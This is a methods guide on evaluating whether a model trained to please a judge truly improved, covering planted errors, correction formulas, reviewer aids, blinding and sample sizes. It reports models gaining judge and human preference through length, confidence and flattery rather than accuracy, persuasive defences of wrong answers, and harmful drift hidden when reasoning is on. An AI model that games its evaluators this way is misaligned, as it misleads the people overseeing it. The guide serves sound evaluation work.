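### Planting errors in answers

Planting errors solves both problems, because a developer can put as many as needed into answers to any kind of question. Researchers have long tested scientific peer review this way. According to *The Peer Review Process*, Godlee, Gale and Martyn added eight errors to a paper in 1998, and no reviewer found more than five. *Keep calm and carry on* describes a larger test at the BMJ, a medical journal, using three papers with nine major errors each. Between 418 and 522 reviewers read each paper, and they found an average of 2.6 to 3.0 errors. Doctors also miss errors in text written by a model. PcMed Project's *Do Physicians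 Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues, in which 20 primary care physicians edited 18 AI drafts of replies to patients. Four drafts contained errors, and on average the physicians missed about two-thirds of those.

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), a study from OpenAI, describes how to plant errors in code. Contractors edited ChatGPT's programs to introduce subtle bugs and described each bug as if they had found it in a review. They were also asked to make sure that a model looking for the bug missed it in at least one of three attempts. The researchers then trained classifiers to recognise edited code. Small models did this poorly, so the edits had left no obvious traces. The written descriptions also helped because people agreed much more about whether a review mentioned a particular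 bug than about the review's overall quality.

To compare two versions of a model, a developer needs planted errors in the style of each. One way is to take a correct answer to the same question from each version and add the same mistake to both, written in that version's usual tone, hedging and formatting. No reviewer should see both answers, since finding the error in one would reveal it in the other. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) used a similar design to study whether programmers review code differently when they think a model wrote it. Participants reviewed files with planted faults. Some saw a passage with a label naming a fictional AI tool, and others saw the same passage without a label.

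Planted errors can be easier to find than a model's own. In *Beyond Imitation*, Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) used a language model to insert 1,164 contradictions into copies of 257 AI conference papers, then tested several automated reviewers on them. The best reviewer found more than 70% of the contradictions that affected a paper's main claims. On papers that their authors had withdrawn because of real mistakes, it raised a concern similar to the stated reason only 26% of the time. The withdrawn papers came mostly from mathematics and physics, so the change of subject may explain part of the gap. But human raters who checked 50 planted contradictions found that 34% did not flow naturally from the surrounding sentences, which could have made them easier to detect.

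McAleese and colleagues found the opposite for code, where people had more trouble catching planted bugs than ChatGPT's natural ones. However, the natural bugs came from answers in which a person had already noticed a problem, so the comparison left out the natural bugs that people tend to miss. Difficulty also depends on which model inserts the errors. In *FLAWS* (2025), errors that GPT-5 inserted into scientific papers were generally harder to identify than those from Gemini 2.5 Pro. *FLAWS* also acknowledges that some of its inserted errors may not be real errors, so a person should confirm each one.

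Planted errors have another weakness, especially after training. Changing one number in a correct answer does not reproduce the persuasive arguments that the trained model in the study by Wen and colleagues gave for its wrong answers, so planted errors may make the new version's mistakes look easier to detect than they are. It helps to copy real mistakes that an audit or a specialist has found in that version's answers, including the arguments for them. It also helps to compare the results with those from known-answer questions. If both methods show a similar fall in sensitivity, the fall is unlikely to be due entirely to either the unusual questions or the artificial errors.

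### Correcting for the errors that reviewers miss

Reviewers flag some wrong answers correctly and some right answers by mistake. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the relationship in a form equivalent to this:

flagged rate = sensitivity × true error rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true error rate)

Solving for the true error rate gives:

true error rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

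*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) credits this correction to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978. Recent papers apply it to model judges, but the arithmetic is the same for human reviewers.

With a specificity of 100%, the formula reduces to the flagged rate divided by the sensitivity. Suppose reviewers flag 15% of the old answers and 10% of the new ones, which looks like a reduction in errors of one-third. Tests with planted errors then show that they detect 60% of errors in the old style but only 40% in the new:

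| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged rate | 15% | 10% |
| Sensitivity | 60% | 40% |
| True error rate | 0.15/0.60 = 25% | 0.10/0.40 = 25% |

A quarter of the answers are wrong in both versions, and the apparent improvement comes entirely from reviewers catching fewer of the errors. A developer who used the same sensitivity for both versions would miss this. With a sensitivity of 50%, for instance, the corrected error rates would be 30% and 20%, still showing a false improvement. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that reusing a calibration across models assumes that the evaluator's error rates stay the same. Training on a judge score gives good reason to doubt that assumption.

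Specificity also affects the estimated error rates. If it were 95% for both versions, the same flagged rates and sensitivities would give true error rates of 18% and 14%, and the new version would again look better. Specificity is close to 100% if only errors confirmed by a source count, as in the procedure for specialist review. The planted-error test has to use the same rule, so a reviewer who flags an answer for the wrong reason has not found the error.

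The sensitivity also has to describe the same unit as the flagged rate. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of a model judge that checked conversations with automated agents, warns against mixing units. If reviewers have a 40% chance of noticing each error, independently of the others, they will flag 64% of answers that contain two. A sensitivity measured on answers with one planted error is therefore too low for answers that usually contain several.

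A small test makes the corrected rate very uncertain. If the 40% comes from 50 planted errors, its 95% interval runs from about 26% to 54%. The true error rate for the new version could then be between 19% and 38%, even before allowing for chance in the flagged rate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) shows how to include both sources of uncertainty. It resampled the reviewed papers and the calibration test results 10,000 times, applied the formula each time, and reported the range of the middle 95% of results.

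*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that the formula requires evaluators to flag wrong answers more often than right ones. When they barely do, the denominator is close to zero and small changes in the data produce huge changes in the result. The formula also fails when reviewers flag nothing. With a specificity of 100%, it then gives an error rate of zero whatever the sensitivity, even though the reviewers may be unable to see the kind of error the model makes.

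If planted errors are easier to find than natural ones, both corrected rates will be too low. The comparison between versions is still valid if planted errors are easier by the same factor in both. For example, if reviewers catch 42% of natural errors in old answers and 28% in new ones, the true error rates are both about 36% instead of 25%, and the new version is still no better. But natural errors in the new answers may be even harder to find than that, for the reason given above. If reviewers catch 42% in old answers but only 20% in new ones, the new version is wrong half the time, which is much worse than the old version's 36%.

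### What helps reviewers find more errors

Giving reviewers more time is not always enough to make them catch errors. The contractors who reviewed code for McAleese and colleagues had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the programs, and took around 50 minutes per example, yet they caught far fewer planted bugs than a model did. The researchers blame short reviews most, then unfamiliarity with particular software libraries, then the difficulty of the bugs. Practice seems to help. In the study by Jain and colleagues, the accuracy of unassisted raters rose from 75.1% to 82.7% between the first and third rounds, although some of that change could be due to which people kept taking part.

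#### Written critiques

Research on helping reviewers with a model starts with McAleese and colleagues, who trained CriticGPT, a model based on GPT-4, to attach comments about possible bugs to particular lines of code. They rewarded it using a second model that predicted how contractors would rate such comments. CriticGPT caught substantially more of the planted bugs than contractors did. When contractors could start from its comments and edit, delete or add to them, other contractors rated the resulting reviews more comprehensive than unassisted ones and preferred them about 60% of the time.

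The critics also reported nonexistent bugs and complained about trivial points far more often than people did. Contractors working with CriticGPT produced fewer such false alarms than the model alone but more than people alone. Help from a critic can therefore raise sensitivity while lowering specificity, and a developer who measures only how many planted errors reviewers catch will miss the drop in specificity.

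McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that one person had rated flawless, most of them not about code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, people who read its criticism agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second person rated answers already rated flawless, without seeing a critique, the rating fell by that much only 6% of the time. The two figures are not quite comparable, because the first group included only answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem. People who had just read a criticism may also have been too ready to accept it.

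In the most direct test, contractors saw two solutions to a hard programming problem, one that passed all the tests and one that failed, and had 20 minutes to pick the right one without running any code. Critiques from an early GPT-4-sized critic did not significantly help them. The researchers generated many solutions to find suitable pairs but only one critique of each solution, and they suspect that this gave the critic too little computation to find the bugs. This was the only one of these experiments that scored people's choices against a test suite. The others used ratings of thoroughness, which can't show that people became better at recognising correct code.

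Later in 2024, *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* tested 29 developers on programs with planted problems. Developers who started from a model's review kept 89% of the issues it raised and mostly looked at the places it pointed to. They did not find a greater number of serious problems than developers who worked alone.

#### Evidence without a verdict

Jain and colleagues found that raters' accuracy depended on the kind of help they received. Their fact-checking model searched the web, selected quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict with a confidence level. They showed different parts of this output to separate groups of raters and compared the groups' accuracy on 280 sentences about which the model was unsure. Raters were right 69.3% of the time without help and 73.3% of the time when they saw only the search results and quotations. This was the only significant improvement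 among nine kinds of help.

These raters were more accurate than unassisted raters when the model's verdict was correct (79.3% against 71.3%) and no less accurate when it was wrong. Raters who also saw the model's reasoning and verdict were right 86% of the time when the model was right, but they also followed the model when it was wrong, so their overall accuracy did not improve. On-screen warnings that the model could be mistaken did not prevent this.

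By the third round, when the raters had more practice, the quotations no longer made a significant difference, and the full output with verdict and confidence made raters less accurate than having no help. A developer therefore can't assume that an assistant's effect, measured once, will stay the same. *Confirmation bias* (2025) also found it hard to give people useful help. Participants checked long GPT-4 answers with online research, and one group received a structured guide to that research written by GPT-4.

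#### Tests

A test can expose an error that a reviewer does not know enough to recognise. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) planted bugs that broke the conventions of a field, such as dividing an annual insurance premium by 365 days in a contract that requires the actual number of days. A reviewer who doesn't know the convention would see nothing wrong with the code, but a test that checks for the correct leap-year premium would fail. Model reviewers found between 0% and 100% of the bugs, depending on the field and the model. Each experiment had only five functions, and none included human reviewers, so the study did not measure how much tests help people.

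The expected results have to come from the specification, not from the program under review. They should cover more than the few simple inputs that the programmers tried in the study by Wen and colleagues.

#### Two opposing arguments

In a debate, one model argues that an answer is right and another that it is wrong, and the reviewer decides between them. Each model is meant to expose the weak points in the other's case. Carro, Mester and colleagues tested this in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), with 507 people and ten little-known scientific and technological topics. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposing statements over three rounds of up to 100 words each. The researchers balanced the groups so that about half the participants began with a false general belief about the topic.

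| Help | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| One adviser arguing for one side | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, one person deciding | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, weighted vote of several people | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Only the two debate results in the table are significant improvements. A single adviser, who defended the false statement as often as the true one, did not help. Critiques may have the same problem, since a critique also presents one side. Discussing the debate afterwards did not improve people's accuracy, but counting their separate votes did. Confidence was also informative. People were at least 85% confident in about a quarter of their judgments, and 75% of those judgments were right.

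The gain is still modest in absolute terms, because one person reading a debate reached 57.6% accuracy and guessing would give 50%. Much of the improvement came from correcting false beliefs that the experiment had deliberately included. In an earlier study, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people reached 70.1% accuracy with debate on claims about COVID-19. Jain and colleagues found no benefit when they showed raters two opposing fact-checks at once. Their raters could search the web, and the two models never responded to each other. Either of these might explain the difference.

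### When the helping model shares the judge's biases

A model that helps reviewers may overlook the same errors as the judge that supplied the reward. Choosing a helper from another company may not solve this. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that errors were about as correlated between judges from different providers as between judges from the same one. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) did find a substantially higher correlation for models from the same developer, so switching developers may still help somewhat. But it also found that more accurate models share more errors, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend.

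Using a different type of judge may not provide an independent check either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language-model judges with decision models, a cheaper and faster alternative, and found that the language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors. Disagreement among the human raters who supplied the labels could explain some of these shared errors.

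A biased critic model can help reviewers find more errors and still make the review more misleading. In the earlier example, a quarter of the answers were wrong in both versions, and reviewers caught 60% of the errors in old answers and 40% in new ones. Suppose a critic catches 70% of the old errors but only 20% of the new ones, because training has favoured the errors that models like it accept. If the reviewers and the critic miss errors independently, together they catch 88% of the old errors and 52% of the new. They therefore flag 22% of the old answers and 13% of the new ones, so the false improvement grows from 5 percentage points to 9.

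That calculation assumes that reviewers search just as hard when the critic reports no problem. They may search less, like the developers who looked mainly where a model's review had pointed. If so, reviewers will be even less likely to catch the errors that the critic misses, and they may approve these answers with more confidence than before.

Developers should therefore measure sensitivity again with the helper in place, separately for each version, and use the new figures in the correction. The planted errors should include some that the training judge is known to accept. If the helper improves detection of other errors but not of these, it probably misses the same errors as the judge. Showing reviewers evidence without a verdict leaves them less to copy. Reviewers can also record their own verdict before seeing any help, which Jain and colleagues note has reduced over-reliance in earlier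 research. Comparing their verdicts before and after help shows, for each planted error, whether the helper led them to catch it or to drop a correct objection.

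## Planning the review and reading its results

People planning a review have to decide what to ask, how many answers to read and how to interpret several measures together. An example with an invented company and made-up figures illustrates these decisions. The company runs an assistant that answers small businesses' tax questions. It has trained a new version to score well with a prompted judge, which prefers the new version's answers to the old version's 65% of the time. The company wants to know whether the answers have really improved.

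### Stating the claim first

Before reading any answers, the review team writes down a claim that could turn out to be false: on the questions customers ask, the new version's error rate is at least five percentage points lower than the old one's. An answer counts as wrong if a false statement or omission could cause a customer who followed it to pay the wrong amount or miss a deadline. A claim such as "the new version is better" is too vague to test, because almost any result would fit some reading of it.

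The team also decides in advance to base its conclusion on one of the five measures, the error rate corrected for missed errors. If nothing had changed and the five measures were independent, at least one would still show a "significant" difference 23% of the time at the usual 5% threshold. The plan lists the style features for the regression and the number of answers to review, so that nobody can add a feature or stop early because of how the results look.

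Reviewers' standards can also shift. *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2026) points to earlier evidence that annotators refine their criteria as they work. If reviewers read all the old answers first and gradually became stricter, the new version would look worse for that reason alone. The company therefore trains its reviewers on separate answers, then shows them answers from both versions in random order.

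### Sampling from the new version

The company draws 1,000 questions at random from recent customer traffic, leaving out any it used in training, and has each version answer every question once. Random sampling includes each type of question roughly as often as customers ask it. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, proves that more elaborate ways of dividing the reviews among types of prompt can't help much when the differences between two models are small and occur across all types. Most of the human comparisons Lee examined fit this description.

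Both versions should run with the settings customers get. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, warns against lowering the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, just to reduce noise, because this also changes the model's behaviour. Whether the model reasons before answering matters too. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, trained a small reasoning model on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. With reasoning switched off, the model's behaviour got steadily worse as the harmful share grew, but with reasoning on, the change was invisible even when three-quarters of the advice was harmful.

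Reviewers need fresh answers from the new version because earlier checks of the judge may no longer apply. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) found that judges trained on weaker models' answers lost accuracy when they evaluated answers from stronger ones. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) proposes a test in which a developer uses labelled answers from one version to learn to predict the labels from judge scores. The developer then labels a small sample from the new version and checks whether the predictions are right on average. In the paper's benchmark, the predictions were right on average for three other versions but too high for a deliberately unhelpful one. GPT-5 supplied the labels, however, so the benchmark does not show how well the method works with human ratings. If the people who supply the labels share the judge's bias, the test will not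 reveal it.

Kaplan argues that a judge's biases cancel out when the same judge rates a model before and after a change, unless the change falls entirely within the judge's blind spots. That may be true of many ordinary updates, but training on a judge score makes the exception much more likely. Such training often changes the model's style, and a constant bias cancels only if the style stays the same.

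### What reviewers should not know

People judge a model partly by what they have heard about it. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026), 162 people each worked with one of six GPT or Claude models on three tasks: recreating an image, writing an outreach message for a sales job and inventing funny acronyms. Beforehand, each participant saw a page that either described their model accurately or presented it as a more capable or less capable model from the same family.

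Before starting the three tasks, people who had seen the inflated description rated the model's intelligence at 5.46 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.79 for those who had seen the understated one. The gap narrowed afterwards but did not close. The description had no significant effect on the quality of the work, which depended on the model's true capability. People's opinions of the model improved if it met their expectations and if they grew more confident in using it. The quality of their work did not predict how their opinions changed.

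GPT-5 scored the work, and its scores correlated only weakly with human ratings (0.30), about as much as the human ratings correlated with each other. Noisy scores could hide a modest link between quality and opinion. The participants were using a model themselves, not choosing between two finished answers. But a reviewer who knows which answer comes from the "improved" version could easily favour it for the same reason, and hiding the version takes almost no effort.

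The company removes version names and shows the answers in each pair in random order. Reviewers might still recognise a version by its style, so at the end the company asks them to guess which version wrote each answer and reports how often they were right. Where blinding is impossible, Morabito and colleagues suggest measuring people's expectations and adjusting for them in the analysis.

Reviewers shouldn't see the judge's verdict either. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, had 410 crowdworkers label quotations from community conversations with themes such as vaccine hesitancy. The overlap between the majority's labels and GPT-4's was 40% when workers had no suggestions, and 81 to 87% when other workers saw GPT-4's labels first. Scoring GPT-4 against the assisted labels raised its F1 score (where 1 is perfect) from 0.47 to 0.79, although its own labels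 had not changed. The task was subjective, and specialists may be harder to sway.

*LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) calls this tendency the rubber-stamp effect. If reviewers must see a model's verdicts, it suggests inserting some deliberately wrong ones to check whether reviewers notice. Judge models need blinding too. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026), including an earlier score and related information in the prompt shifted the scores of seven of the eight judge models tested.

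### How many answers to review

Suppose the company had read only 30 pairs and preferred the new answer in 18 of them, or 60%. The standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4/30) = 0.089, and the 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or just over 17 points, either way. The true preference could be from about 42% to 78%, so the sample can't show which version people prefer. Thirty answers are still enough to find a common fault. If one answer in ten has a fault that the reader can recognise, the reader has a 96% chance of seeing it at least once.

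Lee gives a formula for the number of comparisons needed to detect a preference 90% of the time:

n ≈ 2.63/δ²

Here δ is the distance of the true preference from 50%. Detecting a 60% preference takes about 263 comparisons, and detecting a 56% preference takes about 731. For 65% the formula gives 117, close to the 114 that *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) calculated for its own study of medical answers. These figures leave out ties. If one comparison in five is a tie, detecting a 60% preference takes about 330 comparisons.

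A pilot of 30 to 100 comparisons, which Lee recommends for estimating δ, is a weak basis for planning. In the paper's worked example, a 56% preference in 50 comparisons is compatible with a true preference anywhere from 42% to 70%. It is safer to plan for the smallest difference that would matter. Lee also notes that an inconclusive result does not show that two models are equal, since the sample may have been too small.

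Changes in error rates usually take more answers to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting a change from p₁ to p₂, each version needs

n ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/(p₁ − p₂)²

For a fall from 20% to 15%, this gives 7.85 × 0.2875/0.0025, or about 900 answers per version.

The formula assumes that the two versions answer different questions. If they answer the same ones, both will tend to fail on the hard questions, and Miller recommends analysing the difference on each question to remove this shared variation. With a correlation of 0.5 between the two versions' errors, about 450 questions would be enough. Missed errors increase the number needed. If reviewers catch 60% of the errors in both versions, they will flag 12% and 9% of the answers. Without pairing, detecting that smaller difference takes about 1,600 answers per version, and uncertainty about the 60% raises the number further.

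Ten claims from one answer also provide less information than ten claims from different answers. Likewise, several reviewers' votes on one pair provide less information than the same number of votes on different pairs. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that accounting for this grouping tripled the standard error. The Python library *evalci* (2026) does these calculations.

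A small sample is even less reliable if the developer also tuned the judge on it. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, a judge's agreement fell from 80% on the 15 directories used for tuning to 51.9% on all 54. The 54 include those 15, so agreement on the other 39 was probably about 41%. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the drop, because the 95% interval for 12 matches out of 15 runs from about 55% to 93%. But some of the drop may come from the labels, because senior engineers scored only the 15 directories and a model tuned to their scores labelled the rest.

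The same paper reports that optimising a prompt raised the pass rate by 11.1 points on the cases used for optimisation and by 10.5 points on 19 separate cases. It presents this as good evidence that the improvement generalises, but a 10.5-point gain on 19 cases is only two more passes. A separate set therefore also has to be large. The company keeps its 1,000 review questions apart from any it uses to adjust the judge, the grading instructions or the style regression.

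### The results of the worked case

After the review, the company has these invented results:

| Measure | Sample | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's preference | 1,000 pairs | 35% | 65% |
| People's preference | 400 pairs | 40% | 60% |
| People's preference, style-controlled | the same 400 pairs | 49% | 51% |
| Claim precision | 100 answers per version | 91% | 91% |
| Answers flagged as wrong | 1,000 per version | 12% | 9% |
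| Planted errors caught | 200 per version | 60% | 45% |
| Corrected error rate | from the two rows above | 20% | 20% |
| Average length | 1,000 answers per version | 220 words | 310 words |
| Answers without any hedge | 1,000 per version | 48% | 63% |
| Answers that flatter the customer | 1,000 per version | 9% | 17% |

The company also ran what Kaplan calls a null test, in which it compared two sets of answers from the old version as if one set were new. A clear preference would have pointed to a fault in the procedure, such as a clue that revealed the labels. Reviewers chose the supposedly new answers in 52 of 100 pairs, a result that chance alone could easily produce.

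People preferred the new version 60% of the time, plus or minus about five points, so chance is unlikely to explain the majority. A review that stopped there would have confirmed the judge's verdict. But the new answers are longer, more confident and more flattering, and when these features are held equal, the preference falls to 51% (interval 44% to 58%). In log-odds, the lead shrinks from 0.41 to 0.04, so about nine-tenths of it was associated with the style features.

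The specialists' unadjusted figures also look like progress, since they flagged 12% of the old answers and only 9% of the new ones. However, they also caught fewer of the planted errors in the new style (45% against 60%). If we correct for this and assume that they flagged no correct answers, the error rate is 20% for both versions. The audit also shows no difference, with 91% of claims supported in both versions.

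The review therefore does not support the company's claim. It also doesn't show that the two versions are equally accurate, because the interval for the difference between the corrected error rates runs from about a six-point fall to a six-point rise. The company can report that range and say it found no sign of fewer errors. It may still decide to release the new version because people like the answers, but it shouldn't advertise them as more accurate. Another reason to hesitate is that the new version gives more unhedged answers without a matching gain in accuracy.

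### Patterns in the results

The next table compares this case with three others. All the figures are invented, and the judge's and people's preferences are the same in every row. The last two columns show the change from the old version to the new.

| Pattern | Judge prefers new | People prefer new | Style-controlled | Claim precision | Corrected error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real gain | 65% | 60% | 59% | 91% → 95% | 20% → 12% |
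| Style gain (the worked case) | 65% | 60% | 51% | 91% → 91% | 20% → 20% |
| Mixture | 65% | 60% | 55% | 91% → 93% | 20% → 16% |
| One quality gained, another lost | 65% | 60% | 56% | 91% → 95% | 20% → 26% |

When a gain is real, controlling for style hardly changes the preference, and both error measures improve. The prompt optimiser described in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* produced a gain that was almost entirely style. It filled explanations with keywords, which raised the share that passed the judge's check from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system became no more precise at finding defects.

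In the mixture, errors fall by four points, and about half of people's preference, measured in log-odds, remains after style control. The developer can report the fall in errors as an improvement but should not present the whole judge score as evidence of improvement.

In the last row, claim precision and the error rate both rise. This can happen if the new version says less and leaves out a deadline or an exception. It makes fewer doubtful claims, but specialists count serious omissions as errors. A single overall score could hide this trade-off. Kaplan found that harmful training changed some kinds of behaviour much more than others, and an average over all of them would have missed the change. Developers should break errors down by type and by kind of question, using categories they chose before seeing the results.

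The preference and error measures will often conflict. If the style-controlled preference is close to 50% but errors have clearly fallen, the correction has probably removed the effect of useful content along with that of length, so the error measures deserve more weight. If the preference stays high but the error measures are flat, the answers may be clearer or more relevant, or the regression may omit a style feature that reviewers like. Reviewers' written reasons can help distinguish these explanations, but a reviewer swayed by a confident tone may sincerely write that the answer was accurate.

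### What to do first with a limited budget

The table lists the work in the order a developer should pay for it, starting with the measures that depend least on reviewers' taste. The time budget is 15 minutes per answer for a claim audit, 25 minutes per answer for specialist review and 5 minutes per preference comparison. The table assumes that a program can measure style and mark the questions with known answers.

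| Work, in order | Small budget | Medium budget | Large budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure length, confidence and flattery | all answers | all answers | all answers |
| Questions with known answers | 100 | 200 | 500 |
| Claim audit, answers per version | 40 | 40 | 100 |
| Specialist review, answers per version | none | 150 | 1,000 |
| Planted errors per version | none | 50 | 200 |
| Blinded preference comparisons | 30 | 300 | 400 |
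| Approximate working time | 23 hours | 210 hours | 1,080 hours |

With a small budget, the 30 comparisons are useful only for finding faults and are too few to support a reported win rate. The 100 questions with known answers can reliably detect only a large change, about 16 points if the old error rate was 20%. They can therefore help stop a bad release, but they can't confirm a modest improvement.

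A medium budget is enough for the first corrected error rate. Even if specialists missed nothing, reviewing 150 answers per version would reliably detect only changes of about 13 points or more. Preference comparisons come last because the judge already provides a similar measure, and because they can't separate style from substance without the other work. If specialist time runs short, it is better to review fewer answers than to drop the planted errors, since specialists may miss more of the new version's mistakes and the planted errors are needed to estimate how many.

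Landesberg and Narayan's approach may stretch a medium budget further. A judge that played no part in the training scores every answer, and specialists label a random sample from each version to correct those scores. In their benchmark, where GPT-5 supplied the labels instead of specialists, labelling 5% of the answers cut costs by a factor of 14 and still ranked pairs of versions correctly 99% of the time. Savings will be smaller if the judge's scores are poor predictors of the specialists' labels, which may be harder to predict than GPT-5's.

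The large budget corresponds to the worked case. If specialists caught every error, 1,000 answers per version would be enough to detect a change of about five points. Because they miss some, a developer who needs that precision should use the same questions for both versions and plan for more answers than the simple formula gives.

### What to report

A reader should be able to tell from the report what the developer tested and how large a change the review could have missed. It should include:

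- the claim, the main measure and the date when the team wrote them down, with any later changes to the plan
- the source of the questions, how the team sampled them, and the settings under which each version answered, including whether it reasoned first
- the judge or reward model that supplied the training reward, and any judge used in the review
- the reviewers' qualifications, the time they had, what they could see, and how often they guessed the version correctly
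- the judge's preference, plain human preference, style-controlled preference, claim precision and corrected error rate, each with its sample size and interval
- the flagged rate, sensitivity and specificity behind each corrected error rate, so that others can repeat the calculation
- the number of claims that auditors could not decide, and of answers the team excluded, for each version
- the change in length, expressed confidence, flattery and formatting, including features that the team did not try to correct
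- the smallest change in the main measure that the review could reliably have detected

Miller recommends reporting the difference between two versions with its own standard error and confidence interval, along with the correlation between their scores on the same questions. The versions' separate intervals can overlap even when the paired difference is clear. The correlation helps the next team work out how many questions it needs.
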